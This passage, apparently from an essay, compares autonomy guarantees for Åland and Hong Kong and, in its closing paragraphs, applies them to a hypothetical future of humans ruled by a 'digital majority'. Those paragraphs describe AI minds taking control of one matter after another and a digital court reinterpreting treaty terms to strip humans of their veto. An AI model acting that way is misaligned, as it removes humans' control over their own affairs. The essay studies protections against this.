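| Outside party | The League until 1946, and Sweden informally | Britain, under a treaty with no court to enforce it |
| Main cost to the larger state | Limits on using the islands for defence | An organised opposition inside a one-party state |

Finland appoints the Supreme Court judges in Åland's case, so they are not neutral outsiders, but they are independent of the government whose powers they review. In Hong Kong's case, the Standing Committee is part of the legislature that wrote the Basic Law, and its members have no comparable independence from China's leaders.

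Both territories had only a weak outside guarantor. Åland's parliament could send complaints to the League through the Finnish government. When the League dissolved in 1946, it was unclear whether the United Nations would take over this role. Yet Finland passed new autonomy laws in 1951 and 1991, both with the islanders' consent, and the 1991 law widened their powers. Åland has now kept its autonomy for about eighty years without its original guarantor.

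Sweden's support has also had limits. In January 1939 Finland and Sweden agreed on a plan to defend the islands' neutrality, which meant relaxing the ban on fortifications. Le Nord (1939) reported that Finland budgeted 426 million marks for military measures there. Many islanders opposed the plan, but the Soviet Union's objections did more to stop it. An outside protector has its own interests, and here Sweden's were closer to Finland's than to those of the islanders, whom it had once wanted to bring into Sweden.

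As a party to the treaty, Britain had a clearer legal position in Hong Kong, but few ways to use it. The Joint Declaration has no procedure for settling disputes, and China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 2021, Britain declared China to be in continuing breach of the treaty. It also opened a visa route for Hong Kong residents with British National (Overseas) status. More than 150,000 people have moved to Britain this way, which helped them but did not give anyone in Hong Kong a vote.

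The political risks to the central government differed even more. Finland is a democracy, so an elected parliament in Åland is ordinary there, and few islanders now want to leave Finland. In Hong Kong, a freely elected majority could have challenged a government that Beijing had appointed, and people on the mainland, who cannot vote in competitive elections, would have seen it.

### Whether legal design explains the outcome

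Two cases are too few to show that Åland had the better law. Hong Kong lacked Åland's consent rule, courts and entrenched status, but the two also differed in other ways, and other territories complicate the comparison.

Macau, which Portugal returned to China in 1999, has a Basic Law very similar to Hong Kong's. It passed its own security law in 2009 and never had protests on the scale of Hong Kong's in 2019. Beijing did not impose a security law on Macau in 2020, as it did on Hong Kong. Voters in Macau still directly elect 14 of its 33 legislators, although officials barred leading opposition candidates in 2021. The weak legal design allowed Beijing to act in both cities, but Beijing intervened much more drastically in Hong Kong, where it faced a strong opposition.

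The Faroe Islands have governed themselves within Denmark since 1948 under what is formally an ordinary Danish law, not an entrenched one like Åland's. Eritrea had stronger international backing when the United Nations made it a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia in 1952, with its own constitution and assembly. Ethiopia's emperor abolished the federation ten years later, and the United Nations did nothing to stop him. A thirty-year war for independence followed.

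A consent rule like Åland's might not have protected Hong Kong's autonomy, though Beijing might have hesitated to break such a plain promise. Under the old annexes, Hong Kong's legislature had a veto over electoral reform, and in 2015 it used that veto to reject a plan that Beijing supported. In 2021 the National People's Congress authorised its Standing Committee to rewrite the annexes, including the veto. By then the opposition had left the legislature, after Beijing had four of its members removed and the others resigned in protest.

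If Finland had held the power to interpret and amend Åland's autonomy law, as Beijing does with Hong Kong's Basic Law, it would probably not have abolished Åland's parliament. Finnish governments accept court rulings against them, and harsh treatment of Åland would anger both Sweden, a close partner, and Finland's own Swedish-speaking voters, whose party has sat in most governments. Since the 1950s, the islanders have asked for little that Finland could not accept, so Finland has never faced a test of restraint like the one Beijing failed in 2019.

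The consent rule has still made a difference. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the islands could join only if Åland agreed. The islanders held their own referendum and secured a protocol that protects their restrictions on land and business, which would otherwise have conflicted with European rules on free movement. When the Finnish government wanted to change the autonomy law for national security reasons in 2026, it had to ask for Åland's agreement. Beijing did not need Hong Kong's agreement to impose a security law there, and did so in about a month.

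A consent rule like Åland's seems to work best against a government that respects the law but has good reasons to take back power a little at a time. It gives much less protection against a government willing to ignore it, as the Sioux found when Congress took the Black Hills despite the three-fourths rule. A digital majority that meant humans no harm might still want to take over one matter after another because it could manage each of them better. A consent rule would help humans resist that, but it would be close to useless if the majority were hostile.

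The choice of who interprets the rule would also matter. A treaty might require human consent for any change to "human affairs", but a digital court could rule that the sunlight reaching human farms was part of solar energy policy. Humans would keep their veto but could no longer use it to protect that sunlight. A joint panel like the Åland Delegation would be fairer, but the Delegation cannot act unless all its members are present, so either side could block a decision it disliked by staying away.

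Humans would have no neighbouring human state to act for them as Sweden did for the Ålanders. They might find a protector among the digital minds, perhaps a group of uploaded people with relatives on Earth, or a rival of the dominant group with its own reasons to limit that group's power. The protector would need standing under the agreement and some way to punish a breach. Even then, humans would have to watch for signs that it had come to have more in common with the other side, as Sweden did in 1939.
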